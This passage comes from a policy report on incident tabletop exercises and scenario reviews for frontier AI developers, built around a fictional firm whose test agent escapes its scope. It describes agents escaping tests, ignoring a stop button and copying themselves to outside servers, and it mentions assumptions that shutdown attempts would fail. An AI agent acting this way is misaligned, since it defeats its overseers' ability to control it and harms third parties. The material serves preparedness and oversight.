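| 10:30 | The stop button doesn't respond and the contractor's helpdesk is closed | The engineer | How else to cut the agent off |
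| 11:45 | A dentist in another country reports the same trouble | The duty officer | Whether to warn other governments |
| 12:30 | A journalist asks whether AI was responsible | Both press officers | Who answers, and what they can confirm |

Each inject goes to only one or two people, so the exercise shows whether the news reaches everyone else who needs it. The early injects should also be ambiguous. At 09:20, for example, players can't yet rule out that an ordinary criminal broke into the server and left Larkfield's name as a joke. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in Washington that put players under time pressure with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control. The players first went through the institute's research on AI risks. Such a briefing helps newcomers keep up, but it also makes them more likely to suspect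 AI.

Larkfield's timetable covers just over three hours, and the organisers could compress it into 90 minutes of play. This leaves time for the later decisions but hides delays. A call that takes 40 minutes to get through on a real Saturday takes ten seconds if both people are at the same table. To reveal some of these delays, the organisers can seat the officials in another room and have everyone use the phone numbers they would use in a crisis.

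A control team plays everyone who isn't there, including the bookkeeper, the helpdesk and the journalist. It also decides the result of each action. If the engineer asks the internet provider to cut the line, the team decides whether the provider answers and how long it takes. Larkfield's own engineers know the systems best but may go easy on their colleagues, while outsiders would be stricter but get more of the details wrong. A small exercise can have one of each on the control team.

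The control team can stick to the timetable or adapt it as the players make decisions. A fixed timetable lets organisers run the same exercise with several groups and compare them. An adaptable one lets players see the results of their decisions, and they will stop taking those decisions seriously if they can't. If the engineer has cut the agent off by 10:15, for example, the dentist's call makes sense only if the agent had reached the dentist before it was cut off. The control team should either have that explanation ready or drop the call.

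### Notice and recording

Only an unannounced exercise shows whether the duty officer answers the phone. But surprise makes it harder to get the right people together, and someone might mistake the fictional intrusion for a real one and warn banks about it. Larkfield can announce the discussion and test the phone numbers separately, by calling them on another Saturday and starting each call with "this is an exercise".

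A recording settles arguments about who knew what and when. But a regulator or a court might ask for it later, so lawyers have a reason to tell participants to say as little as possible. At the London discussion, The Future Society promised not to attribute remarks, then transcribed, anonymised and analysed the conversation. Anonymising is easier with 36 experts from 12 countries than at Larkfield, where everybody knows who the engineer on call was. A log of decisions and times, without quotations, would probably be enough there.

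### The debrief and the report

The debrief should start before anyone goes home. The group goes through the injects in order, and the players explain what they believed at each point and what they did about it. The control team reveals what was really going on only after the players have finished, because people who know the ending quickly forget how confused they were.

Suppose the duty officer took 35 minutes to reach Larkfield and got through on its sales line. The group has to establish whether the agency had no emergency number, had an old one, or had the right one and nobody answered, since each fault needs a different repair. The written report then gives each repair an owner, a date and a check:

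| Finding | Action | Owner | Due | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency got through on the sales line | Set up an emergency number that staff answer at all hours | Larkfield's head of security | 14 days | The agency rings it without warning |
| The engineer couldn't stop the test | Install a second way to cut off the network | Larkfield's head of engineering | Before the next test | The engineer uses it on a harmless run |
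| Nobody knew who could warn other governments | Decide who has the authority | The agency's deputy director | 30 days | The next exercise opens with that call |

The officials are responsible for the last action. If the company is responsible for every action in the report, the exercise probably tested only the company's side of the response.

Larkfield and the agency also have to decide whether to publish their findings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released its after-action report on a national exercise, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), with a marking that lets anyone share it. Publication lets outsiders ask whether the organisers kept their promises, but it can also expose unfixed weaknesses to attackers. Larkfield could publish each finding once the weakness is fixed.

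### CISA's two exercises and the playbook

On 13 June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The four-hour exercise involved more than 50 experts. According to CISA, the participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, as well as the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

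The fictional incident was an attack on a system that used AI. CISA divided it into three modules and kept the details secret, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Secrecy protects the participants, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how hard the exercise was. CISA wanted to establish what counts as an AI incident, what information people need to share and how companies and the government could best work together. These are broad aims for four hours, since each person would get less than five minutes if 50 people spoke one at a time.

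The clearest benefit was modest. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact on the other side when something goes wrong.

In the blog post *Thoughts*, one participant, josephtlucas, called the exercise valuable and well run but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. A group like this can contain a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and the Department of Justice has very different powers from the Department of Defense. He suspected that companies already had channels for sharing information but saw more risk than benefit in using them. He also doubted that AI incidents differ much from other security incidents. If he is right about incentives, a longer contact list will help only companies that already want to share information.

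The second exercise took place at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco with more than 90 experts, this time including people from the financial sector. The lessons of both exercises were to go into a playbook for handling AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains what CISA may do with information a company shares, which partly answers the blogger's worry about risk. CISA said that about 150 specialists had contributed through the two exercises, and it promised regular updates.

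Using the exercises to write a plan was sensible and produced a document that people can use. Evidence that companies give notice faster as a result is harder to find. OpenAI took part in the first exercise, and Australia's cybersecurity centre observed it. Two years later, OpenAI took almost three months to notify Australia of the break-in at its statistics portal. Knowing whom to call evidently wasn't enough to ensure prompt notice. But this is a single case, and CISA's exercise concerned attacks on AI systems, so it may not have covered an intrusion by a developer's own agent.

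### Exercises about larger crises

The RAND Corporation has run many more AI exercises than CISA, and for a different purpose. Its "Day After AGI" series concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and recommend a response to a sudden crisis. RAND also intends each crisis to be a sign of where AI is heading. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). This role gives the facilitator a natural reason to press for a decision, but also plenty of opportunity to steer it.

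Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players each time, enough for a real argument. The players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry, but generally not the people who would sit on the committee. The exercises therefore show which questions are difficult, but not how quickly a particular government would answer them.

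Repeating a scenario helps to separate the problems it raises from the quirks of one group. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) draws on four runs of the same crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses the players' difficulties to list capabilities the US government might need, such as better biological surveillance and early warning, with playbooks for using them. This list is more useful than a summary of the discussion, but unlike Larkfield's head of security, who has 14 days to set up a phone number, no agency has to act on a RAND report's proposals.

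The most instructive design comes from RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In three sessions, players faced criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the state had funded and publicly backed. To act against the developer, the government would have had to admit its own failure. The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model that anyone could download and that had few safety constraints, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer would now do little to stop the criminals. In every session, players also discussed when a growing number of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. An official can settle that question in advance, which would help Larkfield's duty officer when the dentist calls.

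Longer formats leave more time to question the scenario itself. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day session that the think tank hosted in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies through several fictional years of competition. The game suits questions of strategy, such as whether a lead in AI tempts a government to cut corners, but not practical checks such as testing an emergency number.

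The London discussion was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the law. Its 36 experts, including people from leading AI companies and government safety institutes, talked for several hours about how to prepare for serious incidents, but did not run an exercise. According to The Future Society, they saw untested response plans and staff who had forgotten their training or learned procedures that were now out of date. The summary contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where exercises are compulsory. It recommends that regulators convene tabletop exercises and that the law require developers, before releasing a high-risk system, to demonstrate that they can respond to incidents. These ideas had notable support in the discussion, but there was no consensus on them.

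If AI developers and governments held a joint exercise in 2026, they gave it little publicity.

### How an exercise goes wrong

Larkfield could easily waste its afternoon on a script that allows only one solution. Suppose the scriptwriter also designed the stop button, and her script assumes that the engineer presses it at 10:10. When the duty officer suggests calling the internet provider instead, the facilitator thanks him and moves on, because the script includes no reply from the provider. The engineer presses the button, it works, and the officials go home impressed, but nobody has found out whether the provider answers on a Saturday. The players have also learned to look for the answer the writer had in mind, which is a bad habit in a real crisis.

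Suppose the head of research can't attend and nobody arranges to phone her. If the facilitator grants permission on her behalf whenever the players need it, the exercise leaves out the wait for her permission, which might be the slowest step in a real incident. The control team should instead make the players wait, or tell them she is on a plane. One consultant Hurley interviewed likes to tell players that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift.

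Unlike most of these faults, a failure to follow up isn't visible on the day. It was also a persistent problem in pandemic exercises. The report might list 11 actions, such as "improve coordination with the agency", without owners or dates. A year later a new team holds another exercise and writes much the same list. Larkfield can guard against this by starting each exercise with the previous report and asking the owner of each action to show what they did. If the emergency number still doesn't work, the organisers can record that as the first finding before the scenario begins.

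### Rehearsing the aftermath

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They mostly expected a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). It could start with a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, or with a criminal who finds a new use for an existing model. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

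OpenAI replied that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable. It didn't say whether officials take part or whether the teams practise shutting agents down. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning that Axios described was largely political and focused mainly on a race to educate members of Congress. The executives saw no chance of regulation passing before a disaster, but they wanted to shape the laws that American leaders would turn to after one. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, interprets this as educating Congress after the incident, but the text in Ya Libnan doesn't specify when.

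Companies may lobby, and it is normal to prepare for angry legislators, but that planning does nothing to restore the bookkeeper's files. Rehearsing a response gives a company working phone numbers and staff who have permission to stop a test, while planning for the politics produces briefings and positions on bills. A company could use the same catastrophe for both and truthfully call both preparedness.

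The distinction also affects what officials learn if they take part. The planners reportedly assumed that attempts to shut AI down would run into trouble, partly because so much of the economy depends on AI investment and partly because anyone can already download capable models. Those assumptions may be correct, and RAND used the availability of downloadable models to make its European exercise harder. But a developer with an interest in the answer could build them into a script in which every shutdown fails, and legislators might leave believing they had discovered this for themselves. An official who is invited should ask to help write the injects and put someone on the control team. The official can also ask which actions came out of the company's earlier exercises, and who was responsible for each, to find out what those exercises were for.

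## Presenting the scenarios to the regulator and being challenged on them

An exercise shows officials how Larkfield behaves for one afternoon. To find out why the company rehearsed that crisis and not a worse one, and where its estimate of 0.04 serious losses a year came from, they need to meet its staff and go through the file. In the EU, this meeting would usually be one of the AI Office's technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission can use its formal powers when a dialogue isn't enough, so Larkfield's staff will weigh every answer.

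### The file

The EU Code prescribes no format for such a file. Larkfield could probably cover its hacking tests in ten pages, with the logs attached.

The company begins with the three scenarios it kept, about the live connection, the other client's machines and the stop button that doesn't work. Then it lists the scenarios it rejected, with a reason and a name beside each. For example, theft of the model went to another team, and the dentist scenario would have led to the same repairs as the bookkeeper one. An official should read the rejected list first, because that is where they are most likely to find any scenario the company dropped for being awkward.

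Suppose Larkfield has thought of ten scenarios and would cope badly with three of them. If it chooses which five to present, it can leave out all three, and the official sees five successes. If the official picks two at random from the full ten, the chance of hitting at least one of the bad ones is

$$1 - \frac{7}{10} \times \frac{6}{9} \approx 53\%,$$

and with three picks it is 71%. This works only if the list of ten is honest, so the official should ask for the original notes of the what-if session as well as the list that somebody typed up for the meeting.

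The file then gives the assumptions behind each scenario and the date they were last checked. It also gives evidence for each safeguard, such as a log of twenty isolation checks rather than the contractor's written confirmation, which is only a claim. The log is stronger evidence if one of the checks failed and Larkfield can explain what it did next.

The remaining uncertainty needs its own page. Suppose Larkfield's figure of 10% for how often an agent leaves the scope of a test comes from four cases in forty trials. With so few trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 24%. The expected number of serious losses could therefore be from about 0.01 to 0.1 a year, even if the other three percentages are exact.

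Finally, Larkfield writes down what would change its decision to keep testing. It might promise to suspend all work on a contractor's template after one failed isolation check.

The company also has to decide whom to send. Measure 8.1 of the Code (interpreted in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026) has developers assign separate responsibilities for overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Larkfield should bring at least the person who owns the risk and the person who checks that the safeguards work. If one person does both jobs, the official will see a problem with the division of responsibilities before reading the file.

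### Questions that expose a weak file

| The official asks | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario did you argue about most before dropping it? | "We considered a comprehensive range." | "An agent that copies itself to a rented server. Two of us wanted to keep it. Here are the notes." |
| When did this safeguard last fail? | "It has never failed." | "Nobody answered 3 of our 20 weekend test calls. A second phone now rings after five minutes." |
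| Who disagrees with this estimate? | "The team reached a consensus." | "One engineer thinks the agent leaves the scope in 40% of cases. We are running 100 more trials." |
| What did you change because of this scenario? | "It confirmed our approach." | "We postponed two tests and moved the alerts to the on-call phone." |
| Suppose the alarm is off. How would you find out? | "That is outside the scenario." | "From the victim. We have no second alarm, and we should." |
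| What would make you stop, and who decides? | "We would reassess in light of all the circumstances." | "One failed isolation check. The engineer on call decides, without asking the head of research." |

The fifth question is the hardest to rehearse because the official can make it up on the spot. A team that understands its own system can work out the consequences of a changed detail in a minute or two, but one that has memorised a consultant's document usually can't.

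Several of the good answers are admissions, and the official has to avoid discouraging them. If the official penalises Larkfield for saying "we have no second alarm" but welcomes "it has never failed", Larkfield will give the second kind of answer next year. The official can instead agree a date for the second alarm and record it in a letter after the meeting, along with the name of the person responsible.

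### The capital review and the power to object

Bank supervisors have held meetings like this for decades. In Britain, each bank writes an assessment of its own risks and the capital it needs to survive them (capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). The assessment includes stress tests and a reverse stress test. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, questions the bank about the assessment, makes its own calculations and sets the bank's capital requirement. When it thinks the bank manages risk badly, it can demand a bigger buffer.

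The bigger capital buffer that a bank supervisor can ask for is hard to copy in AI regulation. Extra capital helps a bank against almost any loss, including one that nobody imagined, so asking for more is useful even when the supervisor's concern is vague. No safeguard works as broadly for an AI agent running on a stranger's server, so an AI official who doubts Larkfield's analysis has to ask for a particular alarm, a delay or a smaller test.

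From 2011 the largest American banks sent the US Federal Reserve a capital plan every year, tested against the Fed's scenarios and at least one severe scenario of their own. The Fed could make a qualitative objection to a plan, rejecting it because the bank's methods were poor even if the tests showed that the bank had enough capital. It did this to Citigroup in 2014, partly because Citigroup's own scenarios didn't adequately stress the full range of its business. Citigroup had passed the numerical test, but it couldn't go ahead with the higher dividend and the share buy-backs it had planned. The American arms of Deutsche Bank and Santander got qualitative objections in both 2015 and 2016.

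Here a weak scenario had a public and expensive consequence, which must have made directors more interested in scenarios. But banks complained that they couldn't tell what standard they had failed to meet. A yearly verdict also gives banks a reason to study what examiners like to read. In 2019 the Fed gave up the power for most banks and began to phase it out for the rest. It said that banks had improved their planning and that it would keep examining their methods in ordinary supervision.

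The AI Office has no equivalent. The AI Act does not require officials to accept a developer's analysis before a model goes on sale, so an official who finds the scenarios poor can keep talking or move towards a formal evaluation or proceedings. A middle option, such as postponing one feature until the developer has redone the analysis, would probably be used more often than a fine. The binding commitments described earlier come closest to this.

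### Severe but plausible

Britain's rules on operational resilience are closer to Larkfield's problem because they concern interruptions to services rather than shortages of money. A financial firm identifies its important services, such as letting customers make payments, and sets the longest disruption it could tolerate for each. It then tests whether it could stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The firm has to assume the disruption happens, so it can't avoid the exercise by arguing that its defences are good.

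Larkfield can still argue about the word "plausible". In early 2026 it might have called a scenario in which several hundred agents escape on one night absurd, but by August nobody could say that. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, told Parliament that frontier AI makes attacks faster, more scalable and more complex, and so raises the bar for what counts as severe but plausible. When a regulator says this publicly, every firm loses the excuse that such scenarios are implausible.

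It is doubtful that firms have caught up. KPMG (2026) reports that over 90% of bank executives believe their institutions could cope with a major AI disruption, but around half have run only one scenario test of it and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG sells advice on such matters, so it has an interest in finding banks unprepared. Even so, when a firm says it could withstand such a disruption, an official can reasonably ask whether and how often it has tested this.

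### Who should write the scenarios

When the firm writes the scenarios, the official learns what the firm knows and what worries it. Only someone close to Larkfield would think of the contractor's habit of reusing settings. But the firm can game this design by choosing crises it survives, drawing the boundary where it suits the firm, or describing its safeguards so vaguely that they always seem to work.

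A regulator that sets the same scenario for every firm can compare their answers and see where their plans conflict. Oakes explains in *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world* that the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario shows how the behaviour of banks and other financial firms might interact to amplify a shock. In the first exercise, which ended in 2024, some investment funds expected to borrow more in a crisis than the banks were willing to lend. Neither side's own stress test would have revealed this mismatch. Something similar could happen if five AI developers all planned to call the same small team of incident responders at the same time.

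Common scenarios can also produce advice that doesn't depend on predicting which one will occur. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee used three scenarios for AI and cyberattacks. Their outcomes depend on how fast firms fix weaknesses, how the technology develops and how soon criminals get the best models. Bailey reports that firms may face many more software flaws to repair in all three. Hurried repairs can cause outages even without an attack, so it makes sense for a bank to practise fast, safe patching whichever scenario it expects.

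Firms game a common scenario by preparing for it and nothing else. The Fed limited this by publishing its scenarios early in the year and applying them to the banks' positions at the end of the previous year, which the banks could no longer change. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing a scenario in February and asking who was on call, and which alarms were working, on a weekend in December. There is no similar fix for the design's other weakness, which is that nobody tests what the officials fail to imagine.

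Regulators and developers who write scenarios together ought to be able to combine what each knows. In Britain, the Bank of England and the industry body UK Finance jointly run the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Breeden (2026) reports in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the group's AI taskforce published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Firms can use them for their own tests. The danger of writing jointly is that the group weakens a scenario until every participant can pass it. Officials who helped to write it may also be slow to admit that it was too easy.

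These designs can be combined, as the Fed did with the first two. For AI, a regulator could take the developer's own scenarios, add one common to all developers, and change one detail of each during the meeting. Changing the details takes no extra work and makes both kinds of preparation less useful to a firm that only wants to look good.

### What became of the call for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’* reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not feel confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident.

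The Committee published the replies on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden, replying for the Bank, rejected the charge that it was waiting to see what would happen and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. But she promised only to use scenarios in the Bank's own thinking and to work AI into its existing tests.

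By November the promise had become more definite. The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 cyber and operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and it scheduled a separate exercise for December on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI incidents. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

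The Committee has therefore got part of what it asked for. It wanted firms to be ready for market shocks caused by AI, such as trading agents all selling at once, but the 2027 test concerns disrupted services. A market test is still only a possibility. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that in October AI was one of several options for the next system-wide scenario and officials had decided nothing. The current system-wide exercise includes a fall in the value of AI companies as one part of a recession.

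The 2027 test also has limits. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, firms take part voluntarily and in rotation, and the Bank publishes findings by theme. The 2026 test, on a failure at a cloud provider, runs all year, and its findings are due in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the 2027 test's findings on frontier AI would appear in summer 2028.

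All of these tests examine the financial firms that could suffer from AI, not the companies that build it. Developers could still be involved in two limited ways. The Bank lets unregulated institutions join its operational tests as observers and advisers, which could include a developer. The Treasury can also designate an AI provider as a critical third party, subject to the regulators' oversight, if its failure would threaten financial stability. The Treasury had made no designations by April, though in July Bailey expected the first within days.

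### Why scenarios turn bland

Larkfield's lawyer objects to a sentence in the draft file in which the engineer admits she has known since March that the contractor reuses settings. The regulator may open a case if it reads this. If the file leaks, hackers will learn where to look for weaknesses. And if an agent does ruin the bookkeeper's weekend, the bookkeeper's lawyer will want that sentence more than anything else in Larkfield's records. Larkfield's lawyer suggests replacing it with "Larkfield continuously reviews its third-party arrangements", which is true but uninformative.

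To illustrate the incentive to stay silent, suppose the candid sentence has a 5% chance of costing Larkfield €10 million in fines or damages, an expected cost of €500,000. The flaw itself has an expected cost of €80,000 a year. Larkfield would spend the least by repairing the flaw and writing nothing about it. Its own tests would be safer, but the official wouldn't learn that other developers using the same contractor have the same problem.

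Candour is the cheaper choice only if hiding the flaw costs more than €500,000 on average. If officials would discover one omission in five, the penalty would have to exceed €2.5 million. The regulator could also lower the cost of candour by promising leniency for anything a firm volunteers. If that cut the 5% to 1%, a penalty of just over €500,000 would be enough.

American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar promise to AI developers couldn't stop the bookkeeper from suing, and a regulator can't sensibly extend it to a developer that knew about a serious danger and carried on.

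Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that vagueness also preserves a firm's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A developer that writes down exactly when it would stop gives up the chance to decide later, when stopping might be very expensive. By this argument, Larkfield would keep its file vague even if nobody could sue or fine it.

### Four remedies

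Confidentiality is the oldest safeguard for developers. When Hillier asked how well prepared financial firms were, Bailey replied only in aggregate, because supervisory information about individual firms can't go into a public letter. Confidentiality protects developers from leaks and rivals, as long as the regulator keeps its own computers secure. It doesn't protect them from enforcement, since the official who reads the information is the one who can act on it. Aggregates also hide less in AI than in banking. So few developers have systemic-risk duties that a line about "one developer's testing contractor" may identify the company to everyone in the business. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a tactful regulator from a weak one.

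Regulators can spot vague answers by comparing firms. If four developers report how many minutes they need to stop an agent and Larkfield writes "promptly", the official knows which firm to question. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made this kind of comparison in September 2026, when it reviewed how financial firms were using and preparing for AI models with hacking skills. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, one lesson was that the value firms got from a model depended mainly on the tools and controls around it. The FCA could not have established that from a single firm's file. But comparison fails if all the firms hire the same consultant, and once a regulator publishes examples of good practice, firms tend to repeat the wording in their next files.

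A regulator can also compare the firm's account with someone else's account of the same firm. In *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional story by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a developer reports each quarter how much of its research it has automated. Government examiners who work inside the company file their own estimate, and a wide gap between the two shows that something is wrong. The group calls this a double-blind test, but that overstates how independent the estimates are, because both sides would use much the same records and could make the same mistake.

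Firms can also share scenarios with one another. In July 2026 the Bank set up a forum where financial institutions with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter. Sharing is easiest when the threat comes from outside, because a bank that describes a new kind of attack looks vigilant. A developer that describes how its own agent escaped looks careless in front of its competitors. An official could collect such accounts, remove the names and give them to the group as prompts for the next what-if session.

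The most ambitious remedy is to agree responses in advance. Mengesha proposes a public registry with a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and clashes between the plans. Larkfield's entry might read:

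> If an agent in a test contacts any address outside the test network, the engineer on call cuts the contractor's line within 15 minutes, without asking anyone. Larkfield rings the national cybersecurity agency within an hour.

An official can test every part of that on an ordinary Saturday. Larkfield also wrote it before anyone knew which customer would be angry, which makes it easier to be strict. The agency can compare its own plan with Larkfield's, and may find that nobody at the agency answers at weekends.

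In support, Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which players stopped cooperating once they no longer knew where the threshold for disaster lay. These games are weak evidence for a registry, because it would mainly remove uncertainty about what other people will do rather than about the threshold. Nobody has yet tried the registry.

Mengesha warns that companies might file detailed responses that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and that everyone might relax because a plan exists. One safeguard in the proposal is a bond that a company forfeits if it ignores its own trigger. The size of the bond matters, because a developer that would lose €50 million by delaying a release would rather forfeit €5 million. Companies can also rewrite their promises, as Meta did when it dropped its mandatory halt at the highest risk level. Some conditional promises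 even allow a company to weaken its safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed for this if another developer passed a danger threshold without such safeguards. A registry should therefore keep every old version, and officials should ask about each trigger that changed.

### Expertise, capture and advocacy

All of this assumes that the official can tell when a fluent answer is also a good one. The AI Office has too few people who can, and has started to use outside experts. A consortium of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory will model emerging cyber risks for the office, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. An official who doubts that Larkfield's agent could guess a password could ask the consortium to test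 it. The consortium would be less help with questions about the contractor's paperwork or the engineer's phone, because those aren't about what a model can do.

The Office also runs workshops. One in January 2027 will cover embedded evaluators, independent specialists who get roughly an employee's access to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises questions including who settles a dispute about the scope of an assessment, how long a developer may delay publication, and whether a report should say when a deletion affects its conclusions. Embedded evaluators could tell an official how long the what-if session lasted.

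A regulator that relies on outside experts risks capture, in which it gradually comes to see things as the industry does. A consultancy that helps businesses install AI has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. The workshop particularly welcomes people who have carried out embedded evaluations or plan to, and some of them will hope to earn a living under whatever rules emerge. But they are also the people who know the subject, so excluding them would be worse. The Commission lists rotation of evaluators and cooling-off periods among the possible topics. Mengesha would have an independent panel with changing members choose the scenarios, and points out that officials can also capture the process by favouring threats that enlarge their own remit.

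The company's staff are another check, if they can speak. The engineer who has known about the settings since March might tell an official what the lawyer removed from the file. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists whistleblower protection and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

Officials also need to notice when a developer is using a scenario to argue for a policy. Larkfield might present one in which a three-month delay lets a less careful rival reach the market first. That could well happen, but Larkfield would also be asking for permission to go ahead, and the official should ask what evidence supports each step in the scenario.

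*The Frontier Scenario* is advocacy from the other direction, openly presented as an illustration of the group's proposals. In the story, government testers find that a model has crossed a hacking threshold, though the company's own tests had put it just below. The company has seven days to respond. It stops using the model internally because its own published rules require it to, and the disagreement is over in a few weeks. The scenario is a clear and useful picture of how an if-then rule should work, but it is weak evidence that the system would work, because the testers have better tools than the company, nobody sues and no rival takes advantage of the pause.

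Americans for Responsible Innovation describes an examiner who notices that an evaluation which used to take six weeks now takes two, and knows to ask why. A fair test of the proposal would also include a scenario in which nobody asks why, because the examiners have shared a canteen with the company's staff for two years and one of them is about to accept a job there.

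## What scenario exercises do to judgement

People at Larkfield and the regulator read a story about the bookkeeper's ruined weekend before they estimate the risk of it. Psychologists have studied how stories and lists of causes affect people's estimates since the 1970s. Their results are mostly discouraging for using scenarios to estimate risk, and somewhat better for using them to prepare a decision.

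### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw the tree with three branches missing.

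Cars could still have the missing faults, so the second group should have put all of those cases under "all other problems". That category grew only half as much as it should have. If the first group had put 40 cars in the three branches missing from the second group's list and 10 under "all other problems", the second group should have put 50 in that last category. It would have put only 30 there and assigned the other 20 to the causes still listed. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

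The experiment compares two groups of mechanics' estimates with each other, not with repair records, so the first group may have assigned too many cars to those three branches because it could see them. Either way, the estimates depended on which branches someone had chosen to draw.

An analyst at Larkfield might compensate for an incomplete list by adding a line for "any other route". The mechanics' results suggest that people will give that line too low a probability. Mechanics also regularly see cars that won't start, whereas hardly anyone at Larkfield has seen an agent escape.

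### Details that make a story more convincing

A story with an added detail can't be more probable than the same story without it. If $A$ is a cause and $B$ an outcome, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B),$$

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which $B$ happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the opposite.

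Some of their evidence comes from a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together, so participants rated the combination more than three times as likely even though it required more to happen.

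Students made the same mistake. In a sample of 245, those who read about a Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood put its probability at 3.1%, while those who read about a deadly flood from any cause anywhere in North America put it at 2.2%.

Much of the error in judging a scenario's probability seems to come from the causal link between its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the age condition applied to a different, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people naturally think about how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both occurring together.

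Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students read about a convicted smuggler and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. Only 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the killing was "to prevent him from talking to the police". Larkfield's scenario writers also added a motive, the penalty the contractor pays for delay, and it probably makes the whole weekend feel more likely than it is.

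A scenario has to be specific to be useful, because nobody can check a vague one, but specific detail also invites readers to overestimate the scenario's probability. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to assess probability.

They add that scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, an attack that needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works with probability

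$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

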